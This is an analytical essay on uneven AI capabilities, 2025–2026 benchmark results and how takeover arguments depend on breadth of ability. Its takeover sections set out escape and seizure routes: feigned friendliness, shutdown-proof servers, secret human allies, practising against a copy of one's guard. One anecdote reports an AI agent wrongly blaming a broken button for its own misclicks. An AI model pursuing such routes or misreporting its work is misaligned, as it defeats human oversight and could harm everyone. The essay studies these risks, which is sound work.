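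| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Some middling scores are averages of very different results. In working memory, GPT-5 got full marks for text, none for sound, and one point out of four for images. In retrieval, it earned four of the six points for fluency and none of the four for avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). It transcribed speech well but scored nothing for rhythm or musical judgment.

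These models score zero for memory storage because training fixes their internal settings, and after that they don't learn permanently from their conversations. A model can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can take in at once, so developers often add notes from earlier sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues consider that a brittle substitute that doesn't scale to jobs requiring weeks of accumulated experience.

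GPT-5 is much stronger than GPT-4, but its profile is also more uneven. The standard deviation of the ten scores rises from 2.7 for GPT-4 to 3.1 for GPT-5, because several domains reached or approached the maximum while storage stayed at zero. These scores are not z-scores, so the size of the figures can't be compared with those for Gemini, but they move in the opposite direction. Whether models are getting more or less uneven depends heavily on what the profile includes.

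The scoring also hides how good a model is in its strongest domains. A model gets full marks for matching a well-educated adult and no extra credit for doing better. GPT-5 would score ten in mathematics whether it were a competent student or the best mathematician alive. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that by October 2025 the best language models were good enough to win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The ten-part profile is therefore useful for finding an AI's weakest domains and for testing the everything argument, but it reveals little about the exceptional strengths that the intrusion argument depends on. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that an AI able to run sophisticated cyber campaigns, or one able to engineer a pandemic, could arrive before AGI.

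They also warn against relying on the total. A system could score 90 with zero for memory storage and still be crippled by amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, so a point gained in one ability makes up for a point lost in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero. That is too harsh for GPT-5 overall, since it is useful for many things, but it would be fair for a job that needs all ten abilities.

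Fixing the ten domains in advance at least prevents a developer from counting only the ones its model is good at. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework with this, but distinguishes the psychological theory behind it from the later choices about how to adapt the tests to machines and weight the results. The theory describes people, and an AI's abilities may not divide along the same lines. An AI could also get full marks for planning on a short test and still be unable to plan anything in practice.

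Graders apply the framework by hand, so new models don't get scores automatically. In August 2026 the Hendrycks and colleagues website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A newer paper, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), uses different categories and estimates eight abilities for several systems. Two Gemini 3 models score highest overall. The systems differ more in overall level than in their relative strengths and weaknesses. Factual knowledge, language and social cognition are among the strongest abilities. Planning actions, working out means to an end, and object permanence are among the weakest. Object permanence is the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight, which human babies acquire in their first year or two.

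### The spread of results in late 2026

These profiles are already behind the newest models. The biggest change since has been on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzles in the Gemini example. It puts a model in an unfamiliar game without explaining the rules, so the model has to work out what to do by playing. Earlier in 2026 the best-known models scored almost zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September and wrote its own programming tools during play.

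The same model scored 99.9% on a second test set-up that used memory features from OpenAI. The software around a model controls what it sees, how it acts and what it can carry over from one step to the next, and here the change in software raised the score by 37 percentage points. The lower score is better for comparing models on equal terms, but the higher one may be more informative about what an AI could do in the world, since neither people who deploy a model nor an AI acting on its own behalf would have to use the plainer set-up.

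Forrester, a consultancy, points out, however, that Astra loses whatever it works out during a game when the run ends. GPT-4 and GPT-5 got their zeros for this same weakness, and Astra still has it despite a near-perfect score on a test of learning new games. Forrester nonetheless declares that AGI is here, using a definition it published in 2025 that is much less demanding than that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

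TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports Anthropic's own results on several other tests for Claude Fable 5.2, which the company released on 9 November 2026.

| Test | What it tests | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.1 | Operating ordinary computer programs | 89.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Specialist questions from many academic fields | 74.2% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Hard software engineering | 69.9% |
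| AutomationBench | Automating work tasks | 51.4% |

The table gives no human averages, so its ranking, with computer use at the top and office automation at the bottom, doesn't show where Fable 5.2 is strongest relative to people. Hardly anyone could answer most of Humanity's Last Exam unaided, while millions of office workers use a computer all day, so 74.2% on the exam probably represents a much larger lead over people than 89.3% at computer use. Fable 5.2 also has a gap that none of these tests measures. It takes in text and images and produces only text, so without other software it would score zero on a test of hearing or speaking. That gap would be easy to fill with a transcription program, unlike the model's inability to retain what it learns.

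Hallucination remains a widespread weakness. The AA-Omniscience test measures both factual recall and how often a model makes things up, and its first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, according to VentureBeat. When Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026, it took first place with 54 on a scale from -100 to +100, according to *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). It also came first in four of the nine tests in a broader index, but trailed three rivals at knowledge work and Claude Opus 5.5 at programming.

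A similar pattern appears in GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering, presumably compared with its rivals. GDPx averages fewer than 20 tasks per field, so it provides only weak evidence of a weakness in any one field. Its creators also chose fields where they expect AI to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate, so the benchmark is poorly suited to finding where an AI is weakest.

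The newest models thus seem to have roughly similar strengths and weaknesses in basic mental abilities, but they rank differently on different kinds of work. Using the best score in each field to describe what "AI" can do in general therefore overstates what any single model can do.

### Weaknesses that have gone, and some that haven't

Visual puzzles show how quickly a famous weakness can disappear. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, well below the human average, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 75%, which was above it. GPT-5.2 Pro then reached 90.5%, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. That is about 1.15 standard deviations above the human average, based on the human figures that Morris and colleagues use. The claim that AI was worse than ordinary people at these puzzles was still true of leading models in 2025, but it soon became outdated.

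AI models' poor results on visual puzzles were at least partly due to weak perception rather than weak reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test, and better than most people, when they received the questions as written descriptions. An engineer also found that enlarging ARC-AGI puzzles, without changing their logic, made models much worse at them. Better perception could therefore raise scores on both tests at once, and an AI given its information as text may be considerably more capable than its results on pictures suggest.

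Other visual gaps had narrowed but not closed by October 2025. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, compared with a human average of 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of where things are, the two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%, still below human performance. On IntPhys 2, in which models judge whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did little better than guessing.

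AI models have also become much better at using computers. Toner describes AI Village, a public experiment in 2025 in which AI models ran online shops selling T-shirts and other merchandise. Gemini sold some, then wrote a blog post that reported the shop's "publish" button was broken. Only one of the bugs it reported was real. In the other cases, it had clicked in the wrong place without detecting the mistake. Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, which suggests that clicking is no longer a general obstacle for the best models, although detecting their own mistakes is a different ability.

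Machines have also made some progress with physical work. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That is impressive given Moravec's paradox, but it still failed about once in every 25 attempts at a repetitive job in a building designed for machines.

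### Toner's four causes

Each of the causes that Toner gives for jaggedness predicts that certain gaps will last longer than others.

The first is how easy the result is to check. Toner's examples of work that is hard to check include business strategy and arranging a child's summer holiday. Camps vary in length, some have bad reviews, and the child wants to go where their friends are going. Planning the holiday isn't intellectually demanding, but it is hard to write a program that checks whether the plan was good. The quick progress on ARC-AGI-3 fits this explanation, since a game has a definite goal. GPT-6.2 Astra's reported weakness at software engineering fits less well, because code is one of the easiest things to check.

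The second cause is that the necessary context can be supplied as text for some tasks but not for others. A programming project already consists largely of text. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages the finances of their research centre at Georgetown. She has to use several awkward university websites, some of the written guidance is out of date, and she has to stay on good terms with the people who can grant exceptions. Toner doubts that an AI built to do this at Georgetown would be much use at another university. Longer context windows don't solve this problem, because they help only with what somebody has written down.

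The third cause is adversaries. Scientists who use a model in their own research want it to succeed, but a model that deals with the public will meet people who want it to fail. Some of them use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or an email in the hope that the model will follow them. Toner accepts that models are getting harder to fool, but expects a lasting difference between friendly and hostile settings. This cause bears most directly on takeover arguments, because an AI trying to seize power would face opponents doing their best to mislead it. Most benchmarks include no such opponents, so high scores may exaggerate how well the AI would do in a real conflict.

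The last is physical work, which Toner thinks is a bigger part of "mental" jobs than people assume. Robots can already mix and test powders and liquids in some kinds of materials research. But Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his experiments, finds that they don't quite work, and builds others. A senior colleague could advise him by video call, and the advice would seem to count as cognitive work because it was given remotely. But it would be good advice because the colleague had spent 40 or 50 years in laboratories. An AI might learn some of what the colleague knows from records and video, though much of it has probably never been recorded.

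Toner argues that because the order in which AI abilities arrive matters, people should push hard now to use AI for defence against cyberattacks and disease, so that these become some of its strengths. If people wait for AI to get better at everything, defence could remain one of its weaknesses.

### Whether the gaps will close

Morris and colleagues also expect jaggedness to last, but they allow that it may be a passing stage, because a sufficiently advanced AI might teach itself whatever it lacked. Khoja and Hiscott argue more concretely that the gaps can close. They consider what it would take to fix each domain in which GPT-5 lost marks. They expect ordinary research and engineering to be enough for vision, hearing, speed, working memory and hallucination. They think only long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough, and that one about as big as the step that produced the first reasoning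 models in 2024 might be enough. Khoja, who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, puts the chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. He has since said, in a note on the article, that newer models have made him more confident.

The 2026 results mostly support them on vision and on learning within a session, but less so on hallucination, where the best model is still far from the top of the scale, and not yet on long-term storage. This kind of evidence is also biased. A benchmark needs a marking scheme, so benchmarks consist mainly of tasks whose results are easy to check, and Toner expects fast progress on exactly those tasks. Models would therefore beat a long list of benchmarks whether all the gaps were closing or only the checkable ones. Evidence about tasks that are hard to check is mostly impressionistic, such as Forrester's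 judgement that current models don't negotiate trade-offs or adapt to a person's preferences over months.

Both forecasts could come true. A model could score above 95 on the ten-part test in 2028 and still be unable to do the Georgetown accounts. It could even do so with only six out of ten for memory storage, if it had full marks everywhere else.

An AI could be better than humans in every domain and still be jagged. An AI with z-scores of 3 in half its domains and 0.5 in the other half would have a $J$ of 1.25, which makes it more uneven than Gemini 3 Pro was in the two-test example, but it would still be better than the average person in every domain. It might be worse than experts in its weaker domains.

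## Takeover arguments and the breadth of ability they need

The best-known takeover arguments differ on how an AI would gain power. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review for philosophers, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) distinguish three ways. The first, which they call supercapability, is that an AI could be so good at the tasks that bring power that nobody can stop it. The second, supernumerosity, is that AIs could become so numerous that they prevail if they cooperate. The third is that people could hand power over because the systems are useful, as when an army lets software control its drones.

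Bostrom and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, rely mostly on the first. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, relies on the second, and the hypothesis of "gradual disempowerment" relies on the third. Bales and colleagues point out that even the first assumes only great ability at tasks useful for gaining power, not a single quantity called general intelligence. Sotala's concept of crucial capabilities rests on the same idea. It is still unsettled how many of those tasks an AI could be bad at and still take over.

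### Bostrom's six superpowers

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom allows that AIs might have very different skills and names six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world. The list below follows *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter. The last column is inferred from the order of events in Bostrom's scenario.

| Superpower | What the AI would use it for | When the scenario first needs it |
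|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | Self-improvement |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals against opposition | Secret preparation |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support | Secret preparation |
| Hacking | Escaping, stealing hardware, money and infrastructure | Secret preparation |
| Technology research | Weapons, surveillance, space transport | Open takeover, or shortly before |
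| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover | Secret preparation, if at all |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if the AI substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation in that area. An AI with the hacking superpower, for example, would be better at hacking than all the world's intelligence agencies, criminals and software companies put together.

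His scenario has four phases. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI", which becomes increasingly able to help improve itself. In the second, the AI does most of the improving, which leads to an intelligence explosion, and it perhaps develops whatever superpowers it still lacks. In the third, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly, and escapes from human control if it has to. In the fourth, it acts openly, perhaps by killing people at the outset so that nobody can resist.

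At the start, the AI only has to be a useful AI researcher. It needs no superpowers, and it could be very bad at conversation, hacking and finance. Something like the first superpower appears when the AI takes over its own improvement, and the other five can come later. An uneven system could therefore fit this scenario much more easily than the word "superintelligence" suggests, provided that skill at AI research can produce the other skills. If it can't, the scenario stops at the second phase.

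The middle of the scenario also requires less ability than Bostrom's definition does. To escape from a laboratory, an AI has to beat that laboratory's security team, and to win its first allies it has to persuade a handful of people. It faces civilisation as a whole only in the open phase. Even then, the six superpowers can partly substitute for one another. An AI that can steal money doesn't need to earn it, and one with a decisive weapon may not need money at all. Strategizing looks hardest to do without, because a wrong decision about when to stop hiding would ruin the whole plan, so a system with the other five superpowers but poor judgement about timing would be frightening but quite likely to lose.

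Bostrom argues that a "wise singleton", which he defines as an agent that is patient, careful about existential risks, internally coordinated and without opponents, would need few abilities to eventually take over much of the reachable universe. Human intelligence would be enough, and so would some sets of skills that are strong in only a few narrow areas. But a takeover has to overcome opponents, and Bostrom's definition assumes there are none. An uneven AI might therefore be able to manage a world it already controlled but have no way of gaining that control.

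Bostrom opens the chapter by attributing humanity's dominance to a slightly larger set of mental abilities than other animals have. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objects that this assumes a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He points out that brains had already grown far more in size and complexity before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to a human with a human's relation to a mouse, but Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

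In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) collects evidence that supports Davis's view. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them. By the rough estimates Grace cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Grace doubts that humans are too similar for the effects of intelligence to show, because the range of human skill is often wide. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst, while something like 400 to 2,800 points separate an amateur from a player who moves at random.

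Grace argues that people are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate knowledge. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat smarter than any individual would therefore contribute somewhat more than any individual, but it wouldn't invent more than a whole society.

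I think this hurts the popular version of the argument more than Bostrom's own.

A superpower is an ability to get results, so an AI that can overcome opposition better than the rest of civilisation combined is powerful by definition. Elephants were never good at any of the six tasks, so they are not a counterexample. Davis's objection applies to the earlier assumption that making an AI more intelligent would eventually give it those superpowers. Grace also expects AIs to be better than people at absorbing humanity's written knowledge and at coordinating, which would give them a share of the advantage that Stone Age geniuses lacked. The size of that share would depend on the rights and positions people allowed them.

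For some superpowers, there may also be too little room to improve on human ability, as in noughts and crosses. Grace doubts that AI could forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because weather is chaotic. If human behaviour is similarly hard to predict, no amount of intelligence would produce Bostrom's superpower of social manipulation. Contests such as hacking probably leave more room, since success depends on being better than the opponent.

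### MIRI and a system ahead in everything

MIRI's *The Problem* assumes a more broadly capable AI than any other well-known takeover argument. It is about artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. MIRI posted the essay on its website in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August. Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), with the slightly weaker assumption that the AI is better than every human at almost every mental task.

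The argument has four premises. The first is that AI progress will not stop at the human level, and that systems as general as humans will probably lead quickly to superintelligence. The second is that a superintelligence will pursue goals persistently. The third is that its developers will not be able to give it the goals they want. The fourth is that an AI with the wrong goals would have both a motive and the ability to disempower humanity.

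For the last of these, MIRI describes the minimum as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Each week would give them about 190 years of thinking time, which MIRI rounds to two hundred years of scientific progress. MIRI argues that such a nation would defeat humanity for the same reason that a modern army would defeat one from the 11th century. It accepts that experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks, just as a car a hundred times faster wouldn't make grocery shopping a hundred times quicker. But it expects the AI to work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run cheap simulations because real tests are expensive. It also expects the AI to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which the AI could test and multiply quickly.

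This argument needs much less than superiority "in all capacities". The AI must be far ahead in science and engineering, stick to a plan, conceal it, and have some way to turn designs into physical objects. MIRI calls technological development the "strategically critical ability". An uneven AI could therefore satisfy the argument if its weaknesses were in other areas, such as writing novels, but not if it was a brilliant inventor that couldn't keep its plan secret. MIRI partly answers this by arguing that a superintelligence could try many routes to takeover at once and would need only one to succeed. But most of those routes depend on nobody noticing in time, so they could easily all fail together.

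The comparison with the 11th century also overlooks the tools people would have. The older army has no modern weapons, but, as Grace argues, people facing an advanced AI would have the best AI tools of their day. The gap between an independent AI and a person with a nearly equivalent tool might be small, especially for large, important tasks where the delay of using a tool hardly matters. The comparison works only if AI quickly gets far ahead of the tools people can trust.

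MIRI doesn't claim that today's models are like this. It expects weak AIs to have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills". *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, part of the online supplement to the book, lists failures from 2025 and earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck in loops while playing a simple Pokémon game. Language models given an easy variation of a well-known riddle about a doctor kept giving the trick answer to the original. Yudkowsky and Soares add that it isn't clear how long this shallowness will last. Current weaknesses therefore don't refute their argument, but they make it depend heavily on how an uneven system would become one that is far ahead in everything that matters.

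MIRI connects the two by claiming that once AI can do something at all, it vastly outperforms people at it either immediately or "very soon afterwards". The main example is Go. In one year, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. In three days, the program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the game to surpassing every human.

Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the claim is false for many things, including chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming. According to Grace, computers reached amateur level at chess in the 1950s and world-champion level in 1997. A MIRI researcher conceded that the wording was exaggerated, and that even Go took about eight years, counting from the first programs that played reasonably well. He defended a weaker version, that once machines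 can compete with professionals, people usually become unable to compete with the machines within a handful of years.

The objection is about those few years. If AIs roughly as good as people at programming, AI research and computer security existed for several years before any AI was far better, everyone would by then see that AI is extremely important. Researchers could study dangerous behaviour in systems too weak to take over, use those systems for safety research, and have them guard stronger ones. Shlegeris thought that a window of three years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely, though he still put the overall chance of one at around 35%.

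One reply from MIRI's side was that each proposal for using the window looks unlikely to work and that the proposals would tend to fail together, so a long list of them is less reassuring than it seems. Yudkowsky replied that going slowly doesn't remove the critical moment. Someone raising a dragon in a city can take ten years over it and learn a great deal while it is small. But at some point the dragon becomes strong enough to burn the city down, and whatever keeps it tame has to work the first time.

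Shlegeris agreed that no amount of testing removes all the risk. He denied that this makes failure likely, because a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. The risk depends on what changes between the safe situation and the dangerous one. He said the worrying case is an AI that behaves well only because it can't yet win.

The history of chess and programming supports Shlegeris and Greenblatt's claim that a window exists. Whether people could use it is much less certain, and uneven ability adds to the uncertainty. An uneven AI is never "at human level" overall, because it is far ahead in some fields while still behind in others. If it improves fastest where results are easy to check, it may learn to build stronger AIs before it can help people judge whether those AIs are trustworthy. The window would then be closing just as that help became available.

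### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of remote workers

Karnofsky's 2022 argument on Cold Takes requires no superiority in any domain. He briefly recounts Bostrom's case and then assumes something more modest: an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. He supposes that a company builds one in about 2036. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he reasons that such a system would take far more computing power to train than to run, so that the company could reuse the computers from training to run a huge number of copies:

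$$\text{copies that could run for a year} = \frac{\text{computing power used in training}}{\text{computing power one copy uses in a year}}$$

The result is several hundred million copies. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and look for cheaper ways to run themselves, which might take the total into the billions.

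People could still switch off the servers, so Karnofsky expects the AIs to acquire computers and property that are safe from shutdown. They might recruit human allies to rent these for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to work for it. From such a base they could make money, recruit more allies and build weapons. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs are hostile and cooperate with one another, because he wants to show what would happen in that case.

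This capability requirement is the reverse of the intrusion argument's. The AI doesn't have to exceed human ability at anything, but it must match it at everything remote workers do. That makes the argument unusually vulnerable to uneven ability. In a workforce of 300 million people, some can do what others can't, whereas copies of a single model share the same weaknesses. Suppose the model fails at a step in the plan 99% of the time. If the failures are independent, a thousand copies are almost certain to produce at least one success. If they all fail for the same reason, they have the same 1% chance as a single copy.

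The Georgetown accounts that Toner describes show how high this floor is, since much of that work happens at a computer and an AI might still be unable to do it. Human allies could fill such gaps, but it would take many of them. If one helper could cover for a hundred copies, 300 million copies would need three million helpers, all of whom would have to keep quiet. A small base would need far fewer helpers but would give up most of the advantage of having many copies.

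Several different models could cover one another's gaps better than copies of one model. But they might also have different goals, and would have less reason to trust one another. Cold Takes dismisses the hope that rival AIs would balance each other, arguing that what matters is the total strength of the AIs against the total strength of humans. That conclusion follows only if nearly all the AIs are on the same side. Grace raises a related doubt about counting all AI labour as hostile, since most of it would go into work its owners wanted done.

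Secrecy also gets harder as the number of copies grows. If each of 300 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance per year of revealing the plan, there would be about 300 leaks a year. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents but doubts they would make the world stop using AI. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid hopeless attacks until they see a chance to act together. His view seems plausible for the first few incidents, but it is harder to believe after hundreds, if investigators could connect them.

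Karnofsky's argument understates the danger in one respect. By Coey's reasoning about weakest abilities, an uneven system that only just met Karnofsky's modest requirement would far exceed it in at least one domain. The first systems to threaten humanity by their numbers might therefore also have some of Bostrom's superpowers.

### Losing power without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI attacking or even scheming. It argues that economies, cultures and states now serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also cannot function without human work and thought, which gives everyone involved a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. AI could end that dependence and thereby weaken people's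 ability to steer.

In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of the economy for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If machines did most of the work, people would lose most of their income and with it their influence over what the economy produces. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would depend less on its citizens. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a state that replaced them with machines would remove that check. AI could also make and spread a growing share of a society's stories, songs and ideas, including ideas that would once have died out because they harmed the people who held them.

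Kulveit and colleagues think that these changes would reinforce one another. For example, if a government replaced lost wages with a generous payment to everyone, that would solve the immediate problem, but citizens would come to depend on the state just as it stopped depending on them. The mild outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, is a prosperous world in which people have little say. In the severe outcome, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities.

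The ability required for each role is low, because an AI can compete by being nearly as good as a person and much cheaper. People already use AI to make pictures and stories that the best human artists would surpass, because it costs little and can tailor the result to each person. The AI doesn't need secret plans or new weapons. But Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of influence to come from machines that are competitive in "almost all societal functions", from labour and decision-making to art and companionship. An AI with large gaps would leave many of these functions to people.

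Some gaps in an AI's abilities would protect people much better than others. Kulveit and colleagues mention that states funded by oil revenue are less answerable to their citizens, so a government evidently doesn't need a broadly capable machine to stop depending on taxpayers. But even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces. If AI could do everything except police work, governments would still have this need, which has long limited tyranny. An AI that brought in most of the revenue and ran the police could end a government's dependence on its citizens, even if it couldn't write good poetry. The political part of the argument may therefore need fewer abilities than "almost all" suggests.

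Uneven ability could also hide the process. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI automates a growing share of tasks, then collapse before the last tasks are automated. One explanation is that while plenty of human tasks remain, people can move into them and benefit as machines make everything else cheaper. Once only a few remain, too many people compete for them. In this model, good wages while AI is jagged would not be evidence of safety, and having some jobs that only humans can do wouldn't protect most workers.

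Grace objects that takeover arguments would also apply to corporations, which pursue goals, can do things far beyond any individual, and don't share all of humanity's values. People mostly keep corporations under control, so an argument that "proves" they would destroy humanity must be flawed. The gradual disempowerment argument can be defended in a way the others can't, because corporations consist of people and need human workers and customers, and AI might loosen these ties. Grace's point about trust is harder to answer. Employers have reason to avoid a worker whose conduct they can't predict, even a cheap one. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive out anyone who holds back for such reasons, but that will happen faster in advertising than in a field where one bad mistake can close the business.

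The step from "people are losing influence" to "people can never get it back" is the least secure. The process would take years, and much of it would be visible. Voters could limit the use of AI in courts and armies, or demand ownership of the companies that profit. Kulveit and colleagues explain why such efforts would meet resistance, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. The lack of a plan in 2025 is concerning, but it doesn't show that societies couldn't find one during a long transition. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. An interruption could matter a great deal if AI were still uneven at that point, because every role that AI couldn't yet fill would still need people.

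### Who chooses the field

In the arguments that do involve a fight, an uneven AI's chances depend on where the fight takes place. Suppose that a single contest in a single domain settles everything, and that the side with the higher level there wins. If the AI chooses the domain, it wins when

$$\max_i\,(a_i - h_i) > 0,$$

so one strength is enough. If its opponents choose, it wins only when

$$\min_i\,(a_i - h_i) > 0,$$

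which is across-the-board superiority. A system that is ahead everywhere wins whoever chooses. This is what MIRI gains from its demanding definition: it never has to say how the conflict would go. An argument about an uneven AI does have to say.

Attackers usually choose how a conflict starts, so an AI that is superb at hacking will attack computers, and people can't make it start with something it does badly. But unless the first attack is decisive, the defenders can respond by cutting off electricity, feeding the AI false information, or prolonging the conflict until it loses track of its plan. An AI's strongest abilities therefore matter most in a short, irreversible attack, and its weakest ones matter more the longer a conflict lasts.

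MIRI quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares the world to a larger chess board on which machines may one day make better moves than people. MIRI adds that real life has many more options than chess, which gives a superintelligence many more ways to attack. Those options also create many more situations in which a superintelligence could have a hidden weakness, as a superhuman player of the board game Go turned out to have.

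In November 2022, the program KataGo was one of the best Go players in the world. Researchers led by Tony Wang then found a predictable series of moves that could beat it. The moves exploited a kind of blind spot and made KataGo blunder in ways that even amateurs wouldn't, according to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Two years later, engineers still couldn't make it robust against such attacks. An opponent only had to know about the blind spot and steer the game towards it to win, even if KataGo was better at Go in general.

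This is good evidence that an AI can be better than every human at a task and still lose at it. KataGo's results against ordinary opponents didn't reveal the blind spot, and knowing about it wasn't enough to fix it. Benchmarks without adversaries could be just as misleading about an AI's skill at cyberattack or military planning. The doctor riddle suggests that language models can have similar blind spots, although that example is from 2025 and such failures tend to disappear.

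The KataGo result is much weaker evidence that people would win a real conflict. KataGo is free to download, so anyone can practise against it for as long as they like, and losing does no harm. People facing a hostile AI might get only one attempt. They would be better placed if its developer still had a copy to experiment on, which is a practical reason to keep one securely. KataGo also can only play Go. An AI that was losing in one field might switch to another, get help from a different system, or detect that the same trick had worked on it twice.

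Shlegeris and Greenblatt hope that roughly human-level AIs could help guard stronger ones. Those guards would have blind spots too, and a stronger AI that obtained a copy of its guard could practise against it in private, much as the researchers practised against KataGo.

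## Harm from strength in a single field

An AI with one great strength might be able to do damage but not cause a catastrophe, or cause a catastrophe but not take over. Sotala suggests asking how much of a crucial capability an AI would need to be dangerous, where the meaning of "dangerous" depends on the harm in question. Damage means something like a hospital losing its computers for a week. Catastrophe means at least ten million deaths, the threshold in Sotala's definition of a major strategic advantage. Takeover means lasting control, which even a very deadly attack wouldn't necessarily give the AI.

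### Cyberattacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds imitation company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests how well new models can attack them. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By May, a later version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

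Small gains in reliability at each step greatly raise the chance of finishing a chain this long. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a 30% chance of finishing would correspond to about 96% reliability at each step, and a 60% chance to about 98%. With only ten attempts per version, luck could explain the difference between 3 and 6 completions. But the later version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had been unable to finish.

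Cooling Tower matters for the intrusion argument because it focuses on computers that run physical equipment, such as a power company's control systems. The result is some evidence that a model can reach such systems, but the plant was simulated and had no engineers who could disconnect it or run it by hand.

Both ranges are much easier than a real target. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, so they didn't have to break in. Nobody was defending the network, and the models lost nothing by setting off an alarm, whereas an intruder who sets one off in a well-run company may soon lose access. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

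AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the next, harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a research company with stronger security and whose designers didn't deliberately leave a way through. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but even that would be high for a network with no planted weakness.

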